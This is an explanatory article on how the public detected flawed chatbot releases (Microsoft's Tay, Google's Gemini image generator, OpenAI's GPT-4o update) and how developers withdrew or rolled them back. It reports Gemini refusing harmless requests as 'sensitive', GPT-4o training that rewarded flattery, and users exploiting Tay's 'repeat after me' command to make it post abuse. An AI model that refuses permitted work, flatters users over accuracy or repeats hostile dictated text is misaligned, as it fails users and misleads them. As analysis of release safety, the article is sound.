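# How the Public Caught Flawed Chatbot Releases, 2016 to 2025, and What It Could Not Catch

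## What does it mean to release a chatbot and to roll it back?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers change their chatbots often. A release is the act of making a new chatbot, feature or model version available to the public.

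Most chatbot releases stay up, but companies withdrew all or part of three well-known ones because the public noticed a flaw. Microsoft took Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, offline within a day in March 2016 after it began posting abuse. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people in February 2024 after users shared historically absurd pictures. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had made it flatter people.

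A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. Of these three cases, only OpenAI's was a rollback. Microsoft and Google switched something off, which is a withdrawal. How a developer can respond, and how fast, depends largely on which part of the product is flawed.

### The layers of a chatbot

A chatbot is an app built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

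A chatbot is built on a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering people.

A chatbot's manner comes from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Staff first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether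 it is safe and whether users like it, and how much each one counts shapes the model's final behaviour.

An invented example shows how that balance can change which answer training favors. Suppose training counts only accuracy and user approval, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval; a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody asked for flattery. The order flips when accuracy makes up about 56% of the total.

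Besides the model, a chatbot has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary prose that the developer puts before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the leaked text was about using tools. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the leaked versions are complete or exact, but if they are roughly right, a system prompt is more like an operating manual than a statement of values.

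Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it and block some of it. The app supplies everything else, such as the chat window, the image generator, web search, and the memory of earlier conversations.

Developers can change the upper layers quickly. They can edit a system prompt in minutes, and Neumann, Sargeant and Singh observe in *Prompt Governance?* (2026) that providers often use such edits as reactive fixes. Filters can be changed nearly as quickly if engineers plan for it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a design that keeps old and new filter versions running side by side, so that an operator can switch back instantly. Changing the model takes longer. Repeating pre-training would take weeks or months. Developers seldom publish how long post-training takes, but OpenAI shipped five major updates to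 GPT-4o in roughly its first year, which suggests a cycle of weeks once testing is included. This difference in speed was visible in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering on contested subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had changed the system prompt while a fix to the model itself was still "in the works".

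Editing the system prompt is faster than changing the weights, but less dependable. Neumann and her co-authors reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about their effects. In some studies explicit instructions reduced unsafe answers, while in others models stayed unsafe despite them. Anthropic also notes that changes to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API, through which other companies' software uses the same models. A system prompt edit can therefore leave a flaw in the weights uncorrected wherever the model runs without that prompt.

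### What developers check before a release

The least expensive check is an offline evaluation, a fixed set of test questions that staff run on the model before release. It works well for comparing two versions on things staff have thought to test and can score, such as mathematics or coding, but it cannot detect behaviour that none of the questions test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, partly because models have sometimes trained on the test questions and partly because the tests cover narrow tasks. In trials across several model versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk can reveal declines that do not show up in overall scores.

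Tests can also miss a flaw because it is rare. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 500 questions, even one that perfectly resembles real use, has about a 95% chance of missing it (0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95). A service with a million conversations a day will produce the flaw about 100 times on the first day. Deployment simulation, a newer check that replays real past conversations with an unreleased model, partly addresses this problem.

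Safety testing is narrower and usually checks whether the model will help somebody do serious harm. It includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, though staff also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A model can pass such tests and still serve a well-meaning user badly.

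In a hands-on check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. They can notice problems that nobody anticipated, which a fixed test catches only by luck. But a few people can hold only so many conversations, and it is hard to weigh a tester's remark that the model feels slightly wrong against a chart showing that it has improved.

The chart often comes from an A/B test, a trial in which some users get the new version and others the old. The developer compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures track what people like or do but don't directly measure whether an answer was true or good for the person who got it, so a flaw that people enjoy can register as an improvement.

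Gradual rollout, which engineers also call a canary release, comes last. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical recommendation for prompt changes, which is to send 5–10% of traffic to the new version, watch delays, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and go back if they worsen. This limits how many people encounter a flaw and catches some flaws that offline evaluation misses. But it depends on which measures engineers choose to watch, and a 48-hour watch will miss a harm that takes three weeks to build up. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also points out that the research behind staged rollout concerns software judged on engagement or system metrics, and that there has been little formal study of whether it applies to changing models.

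### Four ways to correct a release

The most drastic way to correct a flawed release is to shut down the whole product, as Microsoft did with Tay. A developer can instead disable one feature, as Google did with Gemini's images of people, but this works only if the flaw is confined to a part that can be separated from the rest. Editing the system prompt keeps everything running but may reduce the problem without eliminating it.

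Rolling back a chatbot means restoring an earlier model, which removes everything the update introduced, including any improvements. It requires an earlier version that people were content with, and it takes time. In April 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday, began the rollback on Monday, and needed around 24 hours to complete it without causing new faults. Neither a prompt edit nor a rollback repairs the flawed model itself, which usually needs more training.

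*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to organize such responses. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and its options range from blocking individual users, through limits on how often people may use a model and restrictions on features or purposes, to complete shutdown. It also distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. This distinction also works well for milder flaws. Withdrawing a model contains the problem, while editing its system prompt is an attempt at a quick and partial remedy. The paper's table of corrections does not include system prompt edits, although developers now use them early.

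O'Brien and colleagues also worried that shutdowns would get harder. Tay lasted 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days for making things up, so few other products had come to rely on either. But switching off a model that thousands of businesses have built into their software breaks their products too.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft. Engineers ended 15.2% of them with a rollback, 7.6% by adding or disabling a feature, and 7.6% by repairing the code, which takes longer. The rollbacks restored earlier software or settings and, as far as the categories show, seldom an earlier model, so the figures are better evidence of engineers' habits under time pressure than of flaws in model behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing ways of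 responding to incidents do not fit the particular risks of the most advanced AI, and calls for tested playbooks and for tools that can return a system to a saved copy known to be safe.

### Why the developer has to run the model

All four corrections work because the developer runs the model on its own servers or on rented servers it controls. A user's message travels to a data centre, where software adds the system prompt, passes the text to the model version the developer has selected, applies the filters and sends back an answer. None of this happens on the user's phone, so a change the developer makes can apply to everyone's next message. This also lets the developer alter a model without telling anybody. *Test Before You Deploy* is largely a warning about this to companies whose software depends on models they do not host.

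Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Anyone who has a copy controls its system prompt, filters and version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists measures a host can take after release, such as monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and notes that a developer can take none of them with a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, and sites that distribute models can take the old one down. Neither step changes the copies people already have, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the release of weights irreversible.

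Releasing a model for download also changes how flaws are found. The developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with the model, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. However, independent researchers can study the weights directly and may find faults that the developer overlooked. Even if they report those faults, nobody can push a fix to everyone who has downloaded the model.

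### Detection time and correction time

The time a developer took to deal with a flaw has two parts. Detection time runs from release until the developer accepts that there is a flaw, and correction time runs from then until users no longer encounter the flawed behaviour.

In an invented example, a developer releases an update on 1 March, and the new version gives wrong advice about medicine doses in one conversation in a hundred. Some users complain from 8 March onwards, but the developer attributes their complaints to chance. On 29 March it accepts that the update is at fault, and on 31 March it restores the earlier model. The detection time was 28 days and the correction time was two, though the developer could truthfully announce that it fixed the problem in two days. With a million conversations a day, about 280,000 went wrong before the developer accepted the flaw and about 20,000 afterwards.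 Halving the detection time would have spared 140,000 conversations, compared with 10,000 for halving the correction time.

Engineers who run online services use similar measures with different endpoints. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) measure time to detect from the start of a fault until a monitor or a customer reports it. Detection time as defined above ends later, because a developer may receive complaints for weeks before accepting them. The paper's time to mitigate also starts with the fault, so it includes the time to detect, whereas correction time does not.

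In their data on 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025, automatic monitors caught about 74% before any customer reported them. Most of these were technical faults such as timeouts and crashes, and a failing server returns an error code that a program can count. Monitors treat a flattering or false answer as a successful reply because it produces no error code. In the earlier Microsoft data of Chen and colleagues, which covered generative AI services from 2020 to early 2024, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for the company's other cloud services. Reports of bad output often came from users.

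## Why was Microsoft's Tay taken offline within a day?

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the online speech of an American woman aged 18 to 24. People of about that age could talk with it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team had built it from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites a researcher on the project who described Tay as entertainment, while Microsoft presented it on its website as research on "conversational understanding" and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

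By the next morning Tay had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer, and Microsoft had switched it off. The company blamed a coordinated attack it had not foreseen. Critics replied that people who ran bots on Twitter had known about this kind of trouble for years.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates Tay's first tweet to 8:14 am. The Drum's *Microsoft's artificial Twitter bot stunt backfires as trolls teach it racist statements* (2016) dates the last one to 4:20 am GMT, which was 12:20 am in New York. The tweets' identification numbers confirm both times, because Twitter bases each number on the time of posting. The tweets were 16 hours and 6 minutes apart, so the usual figure of 16 hours is right.

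The same method dates other tweets about Tay. Times for activity on 4chan, an anonymous message board, come from the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), where Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, went through the threads that week. He seems to have used Pacific time, since he lists the first thread at 11:00 and Know Your Meme lists it at 2 pm Eastern.

| Eastern time | Since first tweet | Event |
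|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am, 23 March | – | Tay posts its first tweet |
| about 2 pm | 5 h 45 min | Users of /pol/, a 4chan board known for trolling, start a thread about Tay |
| about 7:50 pm | 11 h 35 min | A Twitter user finds that Tay copies text on the command "repeat after me" |
| about 7:55 pm | 11 h 40 min | Somebody posts instructions on /pol/ |
| 9:31 pm | 13 h 16 min | The game developer Zoë Quinn complains publicly about Tay's abuse |
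| 10:50 pm | 14 h 36 min | A user objects to Microsoft deleting Tay's tweets |
| 12:20 am, 24 March | 16 h 6 min | Tay signs off, saying that "humans need sleep" |

Nobody seems to have recorded which abusive tweet came first. As Thomas reads the threads, people on /pol/ baited Tay more or less at random for almost six hours, which amused them but had no lasting effect, until somebody stumbled on the copying command.

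The objection in the table, which TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) links to, shows that Microsoft had begun deleting Tay's tweets on the evening of 23 March. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) dated the deletions to the next morning. Deleting tweets implies that staff had accepted something was wrong, so the detection time was at most about 14 and a half hours. The correction time was then at least an hour and a half, during which Microsoft removed old tweets while Tay kept posting new ones.

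Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge, an average of about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy give approximately 93,000 at the end of April, and deletions probably account for most of the difference. Neither figure includes conversations on Kik and GroupMe or shows how many of the tweets were abusive. The share may have been tiny. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher with a Twitter bot of his own, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that this sort of thing happens to bots that reply to people, even if only 0.05% of the time. At Tay's volume, that would be 48 tweets, enough to generate a day of news coverage.

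### Where the abuse came from

Many of Tay's worst tweets were sentences that users had dictated. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only Tay's post, as if Tay had come up with the sentence. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer describes this in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He analysed tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation was almost always the cause of the offensive ones, but he published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check the proportion. Journalists confirmed that users dictated tweets but were more cautious about how many. The Verge attributed many of the nastiest tweets to dictation, while Business Insider, in a report that the AI Incident Database preserves, attributed some but not all.

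It is unclear why Tay had a "repeat after me" command. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that it was left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that follows hand-written rules. His evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because under the rules he found, the chatbot responds to "repeat after me" by declining to play word games, and copies text only after "repeat this". A forgotten rule is still a plausible explanation, but Microsoft never confirmed it.

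Tay was also supposed to adapt to its users. Such a program draws on what people write to it when composing later replies, so many abusive messages make abusive replies more likely, even to people who have sent nothing abusive. Microsoft pointed to this process in its first statement, on 24 March: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Some of Tay's tweets look like the result. The Verge cites an unremarkable conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, a user suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon asserted it as a fact.

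These examples don't show that Tay learned anything that day. Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases became part of Tay's vocabulary, but he withdrew the claim after searching for later uses of them and finding none. The machine learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all and that its training data was toxic before launch. He found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and he thought most of the replies that drew attention were near copies of older text.

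Merity's account fits what Neff and Nagy report about XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used as the basis for Tay. XiaoIce stored conversations and ranked possible answers from them, and a program that works this way will sometimes repeat insults from those conversations. Merity's account would also explain why Tay called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours. The contradiction looks more like the result of reusing text from many authors than of picking up an opinion from a campaign. But users' tweets that day also came from many authors, and only Microsoft's logs could show whether Tay was repeating those tweets or older text.

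Users could also exploit Tay's ability to comment on pictures they sent. According to Merity, Tay had only a small number of remarks to choose from when it recognised a face. Users could make a harmless compliment offensive by choosing the picture. Neff and Nagy report that people used the feature to get inappropriate comments about Hitler.

Each route needs a different repair, so it matters how much each contributed. Engineers can remove a copying command quickly, but they would have to purge phrases that a bot had picked up from users, and fixing bad training data means cleaning the data and rebuilding the model. Microsoft did not publish a breakdown. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that some people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but he did not say what the vulnerability was.

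### What Microsoft had prepared for

According to Lee's post, Microsoft had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested it under various conditions. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, which Lee said some 40 million people were using in China.

Tay's filtering seems to have worked by topic. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, noted that Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, but not about rape or domestic violence. She thought that Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, was missing too, though Thomas found a prepared reply about it. If Thomas is right, such a filter does little, since Tay could deflect a question about Gamergate and still insult Quinn, one of the campaign's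 main targets. Merity thought that even a simple swearing filter on outgoing tweets would have flagged most of the worst ones, presumably including those that users had dictated.

Lee gave no details of the user studies or the stress tests. Participants in a company's study normally have no reason to sabotage the product and no message board where they can share tactics, so even a large and diverse group would have taught Microsoft little about how /pol/ users would behave. Staff can imitate hostile users in a stress test, but they can only try the tricks they think of.

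XiaoIce was the best evidence Microsoft had. It had been running on Chinese social networks since 2014, and people turned to it when they were lonely or had lost a job. Its developers reported more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy cite them for a figure of 20 million registered users, half the number Lee gave.

The XiaoIce trial, however, took place under very different conditions. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots, suggested that censorship may have protected XiaoIce. Censors would delete forbidden messages anyway, and users who kept sending them risked losing their accounts. Microsoft had therefore learned how millions of people treat a chatbot they like when the state polices what they write. This was weak evidence of how people would treat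 a bot when they were free to sabotage it in front of an audience.

### Could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who had warned since 2008 about software that changes itself in response to its users, reject the idea that this was a specific oversight in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argue that such software always has a vulnerability of this kind, so a developer should assume the software will behave in ways it did not anticipate and limit the possible damage before releasing it. They call the shutdown "reactive, not proactive" and say that Microsoft should have run the experiment in a controlled setting with volunteers.

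Their argument depends on Tay having learned from its users, which is the least certain part. If Tay mostly repeated what users told it to say, the failure was easier to foresee, because people don't need to understand machine learning to guess how strangers will use such a bot. A reader of Thomas's blog recalled that people in the late 1990s abused a similar feature to flood chatrooms.

People who ran Twitter bots were especially unimpressed. Boing Boing (2016) summarised the journalist Sarah Jeong's interviews with several of them. Rob Dubbin's bot, Olivia Taters, replied only to people who followed it. He also used filters, but the bot kept producing tweets that got past them, and he deleted the offensive ones by hand. Champandard, who called Microsoft naive, also believed that most bots that reply to strangers were vulnerable to this sort of attack.

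This makes Lee's defence hard to accept as it stands. Microsoft may well have overlooked the particular command, but this kind of attack was well known among people with far smaller budgets. Their experience also suggests that a longer list of banned words would not have been enough, and that Microsoft needed a smaller or slower launch. Miller and colleagues believe that human monitoring would have kept all of the offensive output from the public. That would have required staff to approve each tweet before it appeared. At five seconds per tweet, one person can check 720 an hour, so Tay's average of about 6,000 an hour would have needed eight or nine people at a time. Replies would have been slower and the busiest hours would have needed more staff, but Microsoft could have afforded it.

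It is also unclear how coordinated the attack was. Reason (2016) was sceptical of Microsoft's use of the word "coordinated", and the timeline supports only loose coordination. One person found the command by accident, another published instructions five minutes later, and other people used them without needing a plan.

### Attackers as testers

People on /pol/ did some of Microsoft's testing for it. Less than six hours after the first thread, they had a working exploit that Microsoft's testers had either missed or considered harmless. Sinders observes that people enjoy finding where a machine breaks, and that its designers need to know where that is.

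A professional tester would also have reported the flaw to Microsoft and explained how to reproduce it. The trolls explained it only to one another, and the screenshots that reached everyone else often left out the command that made Tay repeat their words. Ottenheimer complained that journalists consequently spread a story about the internet corrupting an AI, when the threads showed people dictating what Tay said. The public found the flaw within hours, but people still disagreed about its cause after Tay was taken offline.

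People discovered Tay's abusive replies quickly because its tweets were public. Anyone could search them, as The Verge did, or share them without ever having spoken to Tay. On Kik, an abusive reply reached only the people in that conversation unless one of them shared it. Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft's racist chatbot disaster* (2016) counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon. Deleting Tay's tweets did little to contain the incident because users had already taken screenshots.

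Tay's visibility also motivated the attackers. The first /pol/ thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots, which served as trophies. Miller and colleagues describe Twitter as a "large public stage" and note that attackers who could not see the results would not have known whether they had succeeded. Tay is therefore an awkward example of public scrutiny working well. On a private service, people would probably have noticed the flaw later, but there would also have been less abuse.

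Miller and colleagues also ask whether Microsoft reacted to Tay's tweets or to the outcry about them. Microsoft cannot have been responding to one of the best-known tweets about the affair, a set of screenshots showing Tay going from "humans are super cool" to Nazism, because it was posted at 1:56 am, over an hour and a half after Tay had signed off. The Verge's report came later still. But Quinn complained almost three hours before the shutdown, so staff may have learned of the problem from users rather than from their own monitoring. Microsoft said only that it "became aware" of the abuse within the first 24 hours.

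### The accidental return

Lee promised that Tay would stay offline until Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent, but the account was active again within a week. On 30 March it began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, apparently because Tay was replying to itself. Fortune (2016) reported that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Microsoft then made the account private and, according to The Independent's *TayTweets*, said it had activated Tay by accident during testing.

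This time nobody had to attack it. Microsoft never brought Tay back, and replaced it with another chatbot, Zo.

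## Why did Gemini's flawed images run for three weeks and then stop within two days?

On 1 February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. By 21 February, people on X, formerly Twitter, were sharing Gemini images that showed America's Founding Fathers as Black, the Pope as a woman, and German soldiers of 1943 as Black, Asian or Indigenous. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February and began restoring the feature at the end of August.

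Most of the people who embarrassed Google had asked Gemini for a picture of a Viking or a pope, whereas Tay's abusers had needed a trick to get many of the tweets they wanted. That makes it harder to explain why Gemini's flawed images ran for three weeks.

### Twenty days to notice, one to act

Google's launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, offered the image generator for free, in English, in most countries. The exceptions included the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to The Verge's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate AI images of people* (2024).

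| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Google launches image generation in Bard |
| 8 February | Google renames Bard as Gemini |
| 20 February | Complaints that later spread widely appear on X |
| 21 February | Many users post examples; Google admits that some historical pictures are inaccurate |
| 22 February | Google withdraws pictures of people |
| 23 February | Google publishes an explanation |
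| 28 August | Google announces the return of pictures of people, for paying users |

The earliest posts reproduced in *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet* (John, 2024) are from 20 February. In one of them, the former Google engineer Deedy Das complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that on 21 February the writer Frank J. Fleming made a game of trying to get Gemini to produce a picture of a white man.

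Google acknowledged the flaw that same day. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that staff knew about the inaccurate historical pictures and were working to fix them immediately. Detection therefore took 20 days. According to The Verge, the withdrawal came less than 24 hours after his statement, so detection accounted for about 95% of the time the flawed pictures were available.

Krawczyk had promised a fix, but Google switched the feature off instead and never explained the change of plan. A fall in the shares of Google's parent company cannot have prompted the decision, because the shares fell on Monday 26 February, four days after the withdrawal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, put the loss at $90 billion.

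### The two faults Google named

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation on 23 February. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people because users in any country might ask for football players or a person walking a dog. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

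Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) gives a clear example of the excessive caution. Users asked for glamour shots of couples of different ethnicities. Gemini produced Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused to produce a white one on the grounds that the image might perpetuate harmful stereotypes.

The faults made each other worse. A user who asked for the Founding Fathers got an implausible group of men, and if the user then asked for white men, Gemini might refuse. Neither fault alone would have made it so hard to get a picture of a white person, the complaint that spread first.

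### How a hidden edit changes the picture

Gemini's chat model passed a description to a separate image model, Imagen 2, which produced the pictures. A developer can have software edit that description before the image model receives it, a practice known as prompt rewriting. The user sees the original request and the finished pictures, but not the description sent to the image model.

OpenAI had done this since July 2022, when it began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to requests for its image generator DALL-E 2, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). Developers mainly wanted to offset the stereotypes that image models pick up from their training pictures. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that a chatbot seldom knows who is asking or what sort of person the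 user has in mind, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include a suitable one.

The same edit can help with one request and ruin another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hidden instruction applies whenever a request mentions people without giving their ethnicity. For each of four pictures, the software picks one of five ethnic groups at random and adds it to the description. A request for "a person walking a dog" then produces four different-looking dog walkers, and nobody has reason to object. But a request for "a Founding Father signing the Declaration of Independence" is changed in the same way, to descriptions such as "a South Asian Founding Father signing the Declaration of Independence". The image model has no means of separating the user's words from the added ones. It combines a face and a costume that never appeared together in its training pictures as easily as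 it draws a dog riding a surfboard, an example Google suggested in its launch post.

With five equally likely groups, the chance that all four signers are white is 0.2^4, or one in 625, so nearly every set of Founding Fathers would be inaccurate. The chance that none of them is white is 0.8^4, or about 41%. This instruction would produce these errors without any rule against drawing white people.

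Google confirmed the tuning's purpose and the mistake, but its February explanation did not describe the mechanism. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" add words to users' requests, based on its resemblance to other companies' products and on a user who claimed to have talked Gemini into describing its instructions. The user's claim is weak evidence, since chatbots can invent such descriptions. Other users reported a better test, in which they ended a request with "with a sign that says" and the added words sometimes appeared on the sign. Platformer treated the rewriting of requests as established.

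Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account, citing unnamed people close to the project. They said Gemini sent each request to a smaller language model that Google had trained to rewrite prompts to follow its diversity rules. Google has not confirmed this, and Pirate Wires was among Google's harshest critics. Some kind of hidden rewriting is very likely, but the claims about the smaller model and its training depend on these unnamed sources.

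### Why three weeks passed

One possible reason for the delay is that few people used the generator at first. Google did not publish figures for it. But it was free in most of the world, and Google wrote in the launch post that millions of people already used another Bard feature, one for checking answers against the web, so the potential audience was large. The new name may have brought more people in. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024) dates it to 8 February, though, and another 12 days went by before the posts that spread. (The audience is much larger now. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports 900 million regular users.)

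Perhaps few users asked for historical people. This is plausible because most requests for people have no single right answer. A user who asks for a dog walker and gets four varied ones, for example, sees nothing wrong. The statistician Nate Silver disagreed, arguing in a post that Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced that asking for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". Nobody outside Google knows the mix of requests.

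Even if the flaw affected only a small share of requests, it would have produced many strange pictures. Suppose users made 100,000 requests a day for pictures of people, and 1% named a historical group that the hidden edit would spoil. Users would have received 1,000 spoiled sets of pictures a day, or 20,000 before Google acknowledged the flaw. If the true total were a hundred times smaller, they would still have seen 200. So people probably came across the flaw early but did nothing that Google noticed, because one odd picture looks like a glitch and the easiest response is to try again.

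The model may also have changed after launch. This is the only explanation with support from Google, since Raghavan wrote that the excessive caution developed "over time". He did not say whether he meant the weeks after launch or the months of development before it, and he was describing only the refusals. If refusals did increase in mid-February, that would help explain why the early complaints were about the difficulty of getting images of white people at all. But no outsider seems to have run the same requests early and late in the month, so nobody can check whether refusals increased.

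The last possible explanation for the delay is that no prominent account had posted examples. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Nothing visible happened for 19 days, but once the posts spread, Google admitted the flaw in about a day. Many people could also repeat the experiment immediately. John wrote that one user had assumed others were exaggerating until a first request for images of the Founding Fathers produced the same result. Still, the argument is a little circular, because a post becomes prominent when people share it. Similar posts may have appeared on 5 February and gone unnoticed.

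The most likely explanation is that scattered users saw the flaw for weeks, but it became publicly known only through the first widely shared posts. However, Pirate Wires' sources claimed that somebody had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, the team already knew about the problem for at least part of the three weeks, and leaving it alone became more damaging to Google on 21 February.

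### Was it political bias?

Many conservatives and libertarians took the pictures as proof that Google was imposing its politics on users. Liz Wolfe of Reason thought the company deserved the criticism. A podcast host at Lawfare, a website on law and security, argued that the edits were a deliberate attempt to give people what Google thought they should want. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. Thompson also blamed the culture and wanted Google to remove those who had let it take over, including its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

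These critics found their best evidence in Gemini's written answers. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). A rule about ethnic variety in pictures cannot produce that answer, so the problem went beyond the image tuning. Google co-founder Sergey Brin conceded that the company did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Brin said this was unintentional and that rival chatbots would also produce strange left-wing answers if people tested them deeply enough.

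Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called the variety in the pictures a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". Pichai was harsher in a memo to staff on 27 February, writing that some responses had "shown bias". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) printed the memo in full. Its reporter thought the episode came from technical errors and that nobody at Google had intended to depict the Pope as a woman.

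Some people supported Google's aim of showing diverse people but criticized how the company carried it out. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in Time that Gemini's developers had foreseen one danger, that the generator would show too many white people, but had neglected to work out how people would use it. In her view, a better system would try to establish whether a request was historical before adding variety. Engadget reports that "John L.", whose pictures of German soldiers helped start the row, supported diverse representation but objected to the lack of nuance.

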